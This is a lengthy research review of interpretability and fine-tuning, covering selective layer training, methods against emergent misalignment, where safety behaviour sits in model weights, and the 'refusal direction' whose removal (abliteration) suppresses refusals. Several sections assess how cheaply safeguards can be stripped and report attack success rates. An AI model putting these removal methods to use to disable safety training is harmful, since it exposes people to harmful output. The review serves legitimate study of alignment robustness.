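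Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, used circuit discovery, which searches for the smallest set of connected components that reproduces a behaviour. In Mistral-7B, they compared training 800 components located this way with training 800 random ones that had the same mix of attention and MLP parts. On arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. A larger located set did beat a random set of the same size.

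The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning moves the circuit. Analysing the model before fine-tuning identifies the components that matter at that point, so freezing the rest also freezes components that training would have brought into use. The circuits moved more in the attention modules than in the MLPs. Factual knowledge depends heavily on MLPs, so the researchers think work on editing and unlearning facts has made localisation look more useful for training than it generally is.

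In a follow-up, *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained only the 20% of Mistral-7B's weights that an analysis of the model before fine-tuning had identified as most important. They compared this with training a random selection of weights. The table compares these papers' results.

| Paper | Task | Parts chosen by analysis | Random parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Static Snapshots* | Scheduling, accuracy | 39.8% | 40.7% |
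| *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* | Chinese instructions, perplexity (lower is better) | about 12.3 | about 16.4 |
| *Navigating by Old Maps* | Unlearning biology, share forgotten | 73.6% | 71.6% |
| *Navigating by Old Maps* | Unlearning pattern copying, share forgotten | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| *Beyond Static Interpretability* | Logic, accuracy | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| *Beyond Static Interpretability* | Language understanding, accuracy | 95.5% | 95.0% |
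| *Beyond Static Interpretability* | Arithmetic, accuracy | 55.8% | 43.8% |

The difference is two points or less in five of the seven rows. Training the 12 best layers gave much lower perplexity than training random layers, but training all 36 layers lowered it to 5.75, less than half the figure for the 12 best. The other large gap, in arithmetic, comes from an experiment in which full fine-tuning scored only 15.7%. All methods used the same learning rate, which may have been a poor choice for full fine-tuning.

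Chen, Zhu and Wang then improved the arithmetic result considerably by fine-tuning the model very lightly on 1% of the data, analysing it again, and training the weights that now looked important. Accuracy rose to 87.2%, and to 98.8% when they extrapolated from this small step to estimate where a full training run would lead. The useful information came from a short run of ordinary training, so these results support the suspicion that gradient descent may find the right weights to change without help.

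Even a good method of scoring layers may not identify which ones to train. In *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) scored each layer by dividing its gradient by a measure of its activation size. In two sizes of GPT-2, on three text-writing tasks each, training the four highest-scoring layers worked worse than training four random ones in five of six cases. Layers from the middle of the ranking beat random ones every time, by 10 to 11% in the smaller model but by less than 2% in the larger. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring layers did best among the five-layer sets on two of four tests. Xu and colleagues conclude that no universal rule holds.

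### Estimating the depth of floodwater

Fuad, Qian and Zhu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, met the same difficulty in a practical application. They trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters to estimate how deep the water is in a picture of a flooded street. Eight of its 40 layers bring in information from the picture. They first fine-tuned all 40 layers with LoRA, then analysed the model to find which of the eight image layers mattered most.

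They averaged five measurements for each layer, including how much LoRA had changed its weights, how much its activations had changed and how well a probe could read the depth of the water. Activations changed most in layers 13 to 22, but probes failed until layer 23, where they suddenly succeeded. Layer 23 ranked first overall, followed by layers 18, 28, 33, 38, 13, 8 and 3.

No simple cut-off in this ranking gave a good set of layers, so Fuad and colleagues tested combinations on validation data. The best set of five was layers 8, 18, 23, 33 and 38, which includes the seventh-ranked layer but not the third-ranked one. There are only 56 ways to choose five layers from eight, so a search could have found this set without any ranking.

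Training these five layers doubled the average error from 0.40 to 0.80 centimetres, although 95.1% of estimates were still within five centimetres, compared with 97.6% before. The number of trained weights fell by 88%, from 54.4 million to 6.55 million. Most of this reduction came from leaving out the 32 layers that do not handle the picture, since training all eight image layers would have involved only about 10.5 million weights. The comparison did not include a random set of five layers, so it is unclear what the analysis contributed. The analysis also required a fully fine-tuned model, so the first person to use the method has to complete the full training run that the method is supposed to shorten.

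### How much computation the choice of layers can save

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model computes its output, and a backward pass, in which the program works back from the output to find out how the trained weights should change. The following count for one matrix with N rows and N columns comes from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by an AI company:

- computing the output takes N² multiplications;
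- passing the gradient back through the matrix takes another N²;
- calculating the gradient for the matrix's own weights takes a third N².

LoRA leaves the N × N matrix fixed, so it replaces the calculation of that matrix's gradient with a much smaller calculation for two thin matrices. The total is 2N² + 6NR, where R is the rank. With N = 4,096 and R = 16, 6NR is only about 1.2% of 2N², so LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning.

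Suppose a model has 32 equal layers. Count 2 units for the forward pass through all of them and 2 units for passing the gradient back through all of them, and ignore the small LoRA term. LoRA on every layer then costs 4 units. If someone trains only the top eight layers, the ones nearest the output, the cost is

2 + 2 × 8/32 = 2.5 units.

The backward pass can stop after eight layers because nothing below them needs a gradient. If someone trains only the bottom eight layers, the gradient has to travel down through the 24 frozen layers above before it reaches the ones that need it:

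2 + 2 × 32/32 = 4 units.

This takes as much compute as training every layer. Raschka makes the same point about LoRA, explaining that adapters in early layers still need the gradient to pass through the rest of the network. The compute required depends on the position of the lowest trained layer, and hardly at all on how many layers above it are frozen. Training eight layers spread evenly from layer 4 to layer 32 takes about 3.8 units of compute.

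Even training only the last layer takes 2 + 2/32, or about 2.1, units of computation, because every example still has to pass forward through the whole model. By this count, choosing layers can save at most half of the computation of an ordinary LoRA run, and only if the right layers are near the output. Several analyses suggest they are near the input instead. Pang and colleagues found that gradient scores were highest in the early layers and rose again only in the last few, and the highest-scoring layers in Xu and colleagues' work are near the input.

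Measured training times only partly match the count. Xu and colleagues applied LoRA to five layers of Qwen3-8B instead of all 35 that they counted. When the five layers were near the output, training ran 55 to 75% more steps per second, compared with the 75% predicted by the count, and accuracy was 10 to 17% lower than with LoRA on every layer. When they were near the input, the count predicted almost no speedup, but training was 32 to 45% faster.

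The likely reason is that LoRA adds many small operations, which take longer on a graphics processor than one would expect from their number of multiplications. *Aletheia* attributes its speed gain of 15 to 28% to skipping these operations. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) reports that training half the layers of a Llama 2 model, including early ones, was about 1.25 times as fast as training them all. Any selection of the same number of layers, even a random one, would give this part of the speed gain.

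Other parts of the process can also hide the difference. In the scheduling experiment, the eight layers that probing selected were the last eight of 36, so training them should have taken much less computation than training eight random layers, but both runs took about 90 minutes. Wu and colleagues trained the original weights without LoRA. Training the whole model took them 141 hours, compared with 112 for the shallow half and 107 for the deep half.

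Which layers are trained can affect memory use more than training time. The program must store the activations of every layer the gradient passes through. In the smaller GPT-2 model, training layers near the output instead of the input reduced peak memory by about 56%, which could allow someone to use a cheaper graphics processor.

The analysis needed to choose the layers offsets some of these savings. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, it took 29 to 62 seconds, or about 4 to 6% of the time for a full training run. Repeating it on different samples gave sets of layers that overlapped by only 65 to 75%. Chen, Zhu and Wang found that localisation time grew faster than model size.

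It is sometimes possible to make a good choice about which parts of a model to train without analyzing that model. Thinking Machines found that applying LoRA only to the MLPs worked about as well as applying it to all weight matrices, while applying it only to the attention modules did worse, even with the same number of trained weights.

For ordinary tasks, then, the second premise is only weakly true. Fine-tuning only selected layers can help a model keep its other abilities and can save some computing time. But removing safeguards takes only a short training run, so halving it would save little.

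### Controlling what training teaches

Interpretability can also guide training without limiting it to certain layers. Training data often teach a model several things at once. For example, a model fine-tuned on reckless sports advice written in French may learn to answer in French and also become harmful in unrelated conversations. This spread of harmful behavior is known as emergent misalignment. Two methods from 2025 use directions in a model's activations to keep the model from learning the unwanted behavior while it learns the wanted one.

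Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced, removes the unwanted concept from the residual stream during training. If a vector v of length 1 represents the concept, the program replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (v · h)v.

With v = (1, 0), for instance, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The program does this in both the forward and the backward pass, so the model has to learn its task without using the concept. The method can also remove several directions at once.

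Preventative steering does the opposite. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it together with persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits such as a tendency to flatter. As *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes the method, it adds a vector that promotes the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and takes it away when the model is in use:

h′ = h + αv during training, and h′ = h afterwards.

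The number α sets the vector's strength. Pushing the model towards flattery during training is meant to prevent flattery afterwards. The vector already makes flattering examples more probable, so the gradient shifts the weights less towards the trait. Removing the vector after training should then remove most of the trait.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with several others in nine experiments on five families of models. In each experiment, the training data showed one trait that the model should learn, such as speaking French or adding academic references, and one that it should not, such as flattery, hate speech or emergent misalignment.

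Preventative steering offered one of the better compromises among the existing methods. Concept ablation fine-tuning did worse on average, but better than a method that simply keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral text. The results varied a lot between experiments, and the averages were very uncertain.

The main existing competitor, inoculation prompting, uses no interpretability. During training, it adds an instruction telling the model to show the unwanted trait, then leaves that instruction out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) argues that this is simpler than steering because it only requires changing the prompt. However, it works poorly when a prompt cannot bring out the trait, for example because the model refuses to produce hate speech. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases, and preventative steering worked in two.

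Their own method, inoculation adapters, worked in all three. They first train a LoRA adapter that produces the unwanted trait, then hold it fixed while training a second adapter on the mixed data, and finally discard the first. On average this gave better trade-offs than steering, but the uncertainty is too wide to tell how much better. Here too, a method that learned the relevant change through training did at least as well as one that used a direction found by analysing activations.

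In principle, someone could use these methods to remove refusal by treating it as the unwanted trait. None of the nine experiments by Riché and colleagues did this, so they provide no direct evidence of how well it would work. It would probably save little, because these methods are most useful when the training data mix wanted and unwanted lessons that are hard to separate. Someone who wants to remove refusal can choose the training data, so they have less need to control what else the model learns from it.

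## How much of a model its safety training occupies

Interpretability can offer a shortcut to removing refusal only if refusal depends on a small part of the model that other abilities don't need. Many researchers believe it does. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), for example, treats earlier work as having established that safety relies on less than 1% of a model's parameters. This belief comes largely from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which put the share at about 3%.

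### Separating refusal from general ability

Wei and colleagues studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, which had gone through extensive safety training. They borrowed their main tool from pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting the weights that matter least. Pruning methods give each weight an importance score, an estimate of how much the model's behaviour on some set of examples would change if the weight were set to zero. Wei and colleagues scored every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions.

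The researchers scored each weight for ordinary answers as well as for refusal, because refusing draws on general abilities. To turn down a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is illegal and write a grammatical reply. So they counted a weight as specific to refusal only if it scored high for refusal but not for ordinary answers. If weights 1 to 4 matter most for refusal and weights 3 to 6 matter most for ordinary answers, only weights 1 and 2 count.

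The researchers did something similar with ranks. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, the kind that ROME adds, and each matrix in the smaller model has up to 4,096 of them. They looked for the rank-one matrices that contribute most to refusal and excluded whatever overlapped with those needed for ordinary answers.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, deleting 2.4% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to 92%. Average accuracy on six tests of reading and reasoning fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Deleting less than 1% of the weights left most refusals in place, but an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to break refusals, then worked at least 94% of the time. Removing fewer than 100 ranks, or about 2.5%, raised the attack success rate to 71% and left accuracy at 0.58. Removing ranks from this model raised the rate above 90% only when the researchers also attacked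 the model through its prompt or sampling settings.

The separation was essential. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest refusal scores, including those needed for ordinary answers, the refusals disappeared but accuracy dropped to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the six tests offer two options and the others usually four, so the model had lost practically everything the tests measure. The fall from 0.58 to 0.51 is also larger than "mild" suggests, because it removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing.

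The 92% may also overstate how much harmful help the model gave, because Wei and colleagues counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Souly and colleagues found this kind of scoring far too lenient.

### Freezing the safety weights

If refusal depended only on the located weights, freezing them during further training should protect it. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the smaller model on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instructions, a kind of training that can weaken refusal by accident. They froze a growing share of the weights, starting with those most important for refusal. The table gives the attack success rate after training.

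| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

In the last row, training could change only the one-third of the model that mattered least for refusal, but 100 harmless examples still undid most of the model's refusal behavior. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

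The scores identify weights whose deletion stops the model from refusing, but fine-tuning can get the same effect without changing those weights. Wang and Veitch found much the same for truthfulness, where a trained change worked at many randomly chosen heads. Someone who plans to fine-tune therefore gains little from knowing where the safety weights are, and Wei and colleagues do not think their method makes removal much cheaper.

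### Recognising harm and refusing

Wei and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that recognise harmful requests. They trained a probe on each of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads to tell 420 harmful instructions from 420 harmless ones. About half of the probes were more than 95% accurate, and the worst reached 78%. Deleting the heads with the most accurate probes was a less effective way to remove refusal than deleting the separated weights, producing a lower attack success rate at any given level of remaining ability.

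This is likely because once an early layer adds information about a request's harmfulness to the residual stream, every later head can read it, including heads that don't affect refusal.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) argues that MLP neurons cannot find the harmful word in a prompt by themselves, because MLPs process each token separately. The neurons can only transform or stabilise a signal that is already in the residual stream.

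### Safety neurons

Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight. The word more often means one unit in the middle of an MLP, which has thousands of weights of its own. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for safety neurons in this second sense in versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. Instead of deleting refusal from a safe model, they tried to add safety to an unsafe one:

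1. They trained each model for safety and noted which neurons' activations changed most.
2. They let the version without safety training write replies, and at every token replaced the activations of those neurons with the ones from the trained version.
3. They increased the number of replaced neurons until the replies were nearly as safe as those of the trained version.

About 20,000 neurons, or 3 to 6% of the total, restored more than 90% of the trained version's safety. The same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had no effect. Repeating the training with five random seeds produced lists of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

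This is good evidence that a small share of neurons can be enough, but the experiment's design made that result more likely. The training method could only rescale activations inside the MLPs, so any safety it added had to come from changes there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they do not know what full fine-tuning would do.

They also found that safety and helpfulness use many of the same neurons, at different levels of activation. Copying the activations of a model trained for helpfulness into about 15,000 shared neurons made the safe model more helpful and less safe. This weakens the case for a separate safety region, although Wei and colleagues studied individual weights, which allow a finer division of the model than neurons do.

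### Safety heads

The most extreme claim of compactness comes from *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024). Zhou, Yu and colleagues disabled one attention head in the smaller Llama 2 chat model, about 0.006% of its parameters, and the attack success rate rose from 4% to 64%. They chose the head separately for each request, so this was not one head controlling all refusals. But disabling a fixed group of three heads raised the rate further, to 72%.

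The result depended heavily on how they disabled the heads. The large effects came from making a head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, so that it could no longer pick out the important ones. When they instead shrank the output of a fixed group of heads, the rate rose by only about 2 percentage points on one set of requests, compared with 68 for the first method. The two methods' lists of the ten most important heads had almost no overlap.

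Zhou and colleagues also replaced the chat model's attention weights with those from before chat training, and the model stayed nearly as safe. Refusal evidently depends on these heads, but safety training did not create their function. Safety training seems to use an ability to read requests that the model already had. The share of a model that refusal depends on can therefore be very different from the share that safety training changed.

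Other researchers have found different heads, or heads that matter much less. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked heads by how strongly their output points along the refusal direction, which separates refused requests from others in the model's activations. It located the safety heads mainly in the middle and later layers of the same Llama 2 model, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found them mainly in the early layers. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that silencing up to 20 safety heads undid at most one refusal in each of three newer models. However, it silenced the heads' output, a method that had barely worked for Zhou and colleagues either.

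### Whether the measurements agree

If a model has a definite safety region, a method should find roughly the same region whichever harmful requests a researcher uses. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, checked this for four methods, including that of Wei and colleagues. They ran each method on ten sets of requests and measured

overlap = (parts that all ten runs selected) / (parts that at least one run selected).

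An overlap of 1 means that every run selected the same parts. If two runs each select 100 weights and share 60 of them, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43.

Li and colleagues could not reproduce the original findings for the fourth method, which looks for whole layers. The other three gave overlaps mostly between 0.28 and 0.72. The overlap fell when they excluded the parts that also serve general ability, so the parts that supposedly serve safety alone were the least stable. In one test on Llama 2 it fell from 0.29 to 0.18, and for a method that selects neurons it fell from about 0.5 or 0.6 to less than 0.2.

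The weights identified also depended on the subject of the requests. With the importance scores that Wei and colleagues used, requests about similar kinds of harm tended to lead to similar weights, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. A method that locates the weights behind refusals about drugs may miss some that matter for cybercrime.

These overlaps are lower than expected for a fixed region but far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost nothing. Li and colleagues say they tested the methods' consistency and did not disprove their effects. They suggest that other neurons may take over when someone interferes with the usual ones, or that the region may have no sharp boundary. If changing any of several sets of weights can disable a safeguard, two researchers can both succeed without agreeing on where it is located.

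The size of the region also depends partly on where researchers set the threshold. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) starts from the top 3% of neurons in each layer, then removes those active on ordinary text. Disabling the remaining neurons made the model much less safe, while disabling random neurons had little effect. This shows that the selected neurons are important, but a different threshold would have given a different percentage.

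Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety training changes a model's weights in different directions from other training. They compared five Llama and Qwen models before and after alignment and found the directions that accounted for most of the change. Then they trained the aligned models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful replies, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. This preserved more of the mathematical skill than keeping the part along random directions, but also more of the harmfulness. When they trained on a mixture of the two and removed the part along those directions instead, skill and harmfulness fell together.

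Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training has a strong effect in these directions, whatever it teaches. Their result counts against the idea that safety training as a whole occupies a separate part of the weights. It is weaker evidence against the existence of a small separable part, because the largest changes during alignment need not be the ones that determine whether the model refuses.

### Spreading refusal through training

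The way a developer trains a model also affects how compact refusal is. Huang and colleagues retrained four models on a few hundred harmful requests with safe replies, mixed with ordinary instructions. During the safety examples, they switched off a random half of the attention heads at each step so that the model could not rely on just a few of them. Afterwards, harmful replies increased much more slowly as they disabled more heads. General ability changed little, with Llama 3's score on a broad knowledge test falling from 65.0% to 63.8%.

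*NeuronGuard* and *No Single Neuron of Failure* (both August 2026) apply the same idea to neurons. They find the neurons that currently dominate refusal and suppress them during training, which forces other neurons to take over. *NeuronGuard* repeats the search at intervals because the important neurons change during training.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the most direct comparison with the original experiment. It trained models to refuse in several redundant ways, then used the procedure of Wei and colleagues to find safety neurons and disable them. This reduced the retrained models' ordinary ability much more than it reduced that of the original models. Compactness therefore seems to result from common training methods, which do not favor backup ways of refusing, and developers can change it.

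### Evidence from newer models

Most of this research uses models from 2023 and 2024 with fewer than 15 billion parameters. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (October 2026) still tested the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as Wei and colleagues. Changing 0.19% of its weights gave an attack success rate of 53% and left the model's ability close to the original. This adds to the evidence that refusal is fragile in Llama 2, but provides little evidence about other models.

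The broader claim, that some neurons matter far more than others, has held up better. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that disabling the safety neurons located in a recent Qwen model reduced safety far more than disabling random ones. Training those neurons also improved safety more than training the same number of random neurons in the same layers. Targeted training had a clearer advantage here than in most experiments on ordinary tasks, although it was used to strengthen a safeguard, not remove one.

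The location of the weights important to safety is less consistent across types of model. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many of them are in the attention modules in ordinary models, but that they are mostly in the MLPs in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in models that reason before answering, a small share of attention heads works against refusal. Whether such a model refuses therefore depends on the balance between these heads and the parts that promote refusal. Someone who wants to alter a newer model would get limited use from a map of the safety weights in Llama 2, and would probably have to repeat the analysis.

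## The refusal direction

Methods that search for the weights responsible for refusal select somewhat different ones each time. But in many chat models, a single direction in activation space largely controls whether the model refuses. Refusal ablation, popularly called abliteration, removes this direction from the model's activations or weights.

### Directions and group means

An activation h with 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector r of length 1. The dot product r · h, which can depend on all 4,096 numbers, measures how far h extends along r.

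The refusal direction is the difference between two group means:

d = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests).

Dividing d by its length gives r. In a model with only two numbers per activation, harmful requests might average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one cancels what they have in common, so d is (4, 0) and r is (1, 0), the first axis.

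Adding d to a harmless request's activation changes (1, 2) to (5, 2), so the rest of the model treats the request as harmful. Removing the direction deletes the component along r, as concept ablation fine-tuning does, so (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). If the model uses the first number to decide whether to refuse, it loses that information but keeps everything in the second. Anyone with the weights can make the removal permanent by changing them so that the model never produces this component.

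Removing the direction also changes the model's activations on harmless requests. In the example, these average 1 on the first axis, and the removal erases that component. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists this overlap with ordinary activations among the method's weaknesses.

### Results in 13 chat models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing a single direction, selected separately for each model, suppressed these refusals, and a separate model that screens text for harmful content judged many of the new replies unsafe.

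Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers could switch refusal both off and on, which is much stronger evidence that the direction controls refusal than a successful probe would be.

The models kept most of their abilities. The largest Llama 3 model's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Apart from one Qwen and one Yi model, the changes were within the margin of error. Deleting the weights that Wei and colleagues had located in Llama 2 damaged that model's abilities considerably more.

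The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, where scores fell consistently. The same Llama 3 model dropped from 61.8% to 59.5%. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. But part of the drop probably came from an imprecise choice of direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimised direction instead of a difference in means, which made the drop in TruthfulQA scores 40% smaller on average across seven models.

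There is also some evidence that models use the direction in normal operation. In the smallest Qwen model, harmful requests produced a large component along the direction. When Arditi and colleagues appended an adversarial suffix, the component shrank to roughly the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The adversarial suffix drew attention away from the request in the attention heads that contribute most to the direction. However, they examined only one adversarial suffix in one model.

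### The effect of the system prompt

The same paper's most awkward result concerns system prompts, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation. The table shows the attack success rate on 159 harmful requests after the direction is removed.

| Model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
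| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. Further tests suggested that the wording does not fully explain the difference, and that the two families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

The system prompt offers no real protection, because anyone who runs the model can leave it out. But its effect casts doubt on the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. The researchers removed the direction at every layer and every token, so if all of Llama 2's refusals had depended on it, the system prompt should have made little difference. Llama 2 probably has another way of refusing, which the system prompt strengthens.

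### What the direction represents

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say that what the direction represents remains unclear. It could be refusal, or something like harm or danger.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished between these possibilities by examining harmful requests that a model wrongly answered and harmless ones that it wrongly refused. At the end of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they resembled those for other requests that it answered. The model therefore seems to represent how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it.

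The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so one cannot distinguish the two by refusals alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". When the request was about baking a cake, the models answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. When the request was about making a bomb, the models answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the refusal direction made the models see more harm, one would expect the answer to stay "Certainly".

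When Zhao and colleagues presented the work online, a reader objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it. The researchers replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. In their view, it works in a fairly shallow way, by making the model produce words that express refusal.

If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, removing the refusal direction would stop it from refusing harmful requests but not from recognising them. Deliberate fine-tuning seems to do something similar. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal judgement of harmfulness. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal.

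The direction does not appear to hold the hazardous knowledge either. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, 2026) asked two models questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused some open-ended questions but almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form. In Llama 3.1, the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 for open-ended questions that the model usually refused and 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions. Removing the direction left the multiple-choice answers essentially unchanged. The pattern was much weaker in the other model, Qwen3-8B.

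*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that a researcher named Petrov got no working refusal direction when the harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones. The usual difference in means may therefore reflect the requests' topics as well as whether the model refuses them.

### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the claim that there is only one refusal direction. They kept each model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to search for vectors that control refusal. They also looked for regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a two-dimensional cone, then every mixture of the two with positive weights, such as (0.6, 0.8), must also control refusal.

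They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. When a cone had more dimensions, more of the directions they sampled from it worked poorly. Bigger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions, possibly because their residual streams also have more dimensions. The residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the smallest Qwen model they tested and 5,120 in the largest.

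Two directions at right angles can still belong to the same mechanism. Removing one early in the model changes what later layers compute and can weaken the other. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen, so they introduced a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and suppressed refusals better than random ones, although each new direction worked less well than the one before. In a small Gemma model, removing four of them together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

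These directions come from optimisation, which may find directions that the model does not normally use, as it did for truthfulness in Wang and Veitch's experiments. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answer this objection by training adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes overcame 36% of refusals, so at least some inputs can act on that direction. However, they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

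*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) cites work by Hildebrandt and colleagues in which the activations behind refusal form a curved shape that is more complex than a cone, which represents refusal with straight lines.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests, for instance when a question leaves out necessary information or asks for something they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the Gemma model, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

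Adding them nevertheless had similar effects. The test set contained 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that each model refused half of each group before any direction was added. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma raised refusals to between 92% and 100% in both groups. The style of the refusals differed. One direction produced refusals emphasizing that the model is not human, another produced brief statements that it did not understand, and others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

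This similarity is less surprising than it sounds, because a push strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything leaves little room for differences. There were also exceptions, such as in Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests barely changed the refusal rate.

Removing the directions revealed larger differences. On a shared set of refused requests, removing the direction for a single category usually reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals. Removing one direction calculated from all 11 categories reversed 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a direction for safety refusals largely eliminated refusals of that kind but left 30% to 50% of refusals in several other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the low figures for single categories on the shared set, but both results suggest that the categories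 overlap but are not identical.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find out what the 11 directions share. Sparse autoencoders break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small core of features was active across the categories, and a longer list appeared in only one or a few. The 11 directions could therefore be different mixtures of largely the same features.

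### Control without the whole mechanism

A direction can control refusal without accounting for all of it. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses whenever a + b is greater than 2, where a and b are the components of an activation along two different directions.

- A harmful request has a = 2 and b = 1. The sum is 3, so the model refuses.
- Removing the first direction leaves 1, and removing the second leaves 2. Either is enough to make the model answer.
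- A harmless request has a = 0 and b = 0. Adding 3 along either direction makes the model refuse.

A researcher who studied only a could stop refusals by removing it and cause them by adding it, and might conclude that a was the whole mechanism. Someone who studied only b could conclude the same about b. But if a system prompt raises b to 3 for harmful requests, removing a still leaves 3, and the model refuses anyway, much as Llama 2 did.

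Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest another reason why one direction can affect refusals across many kinds of request. Harmfulness directions vary with the type of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A model may detect requests about fraud and weapons in different ways but use a similar signal to refuse both. Blocking that signal would affect both kinds of refusal, however complex the earlier processing.

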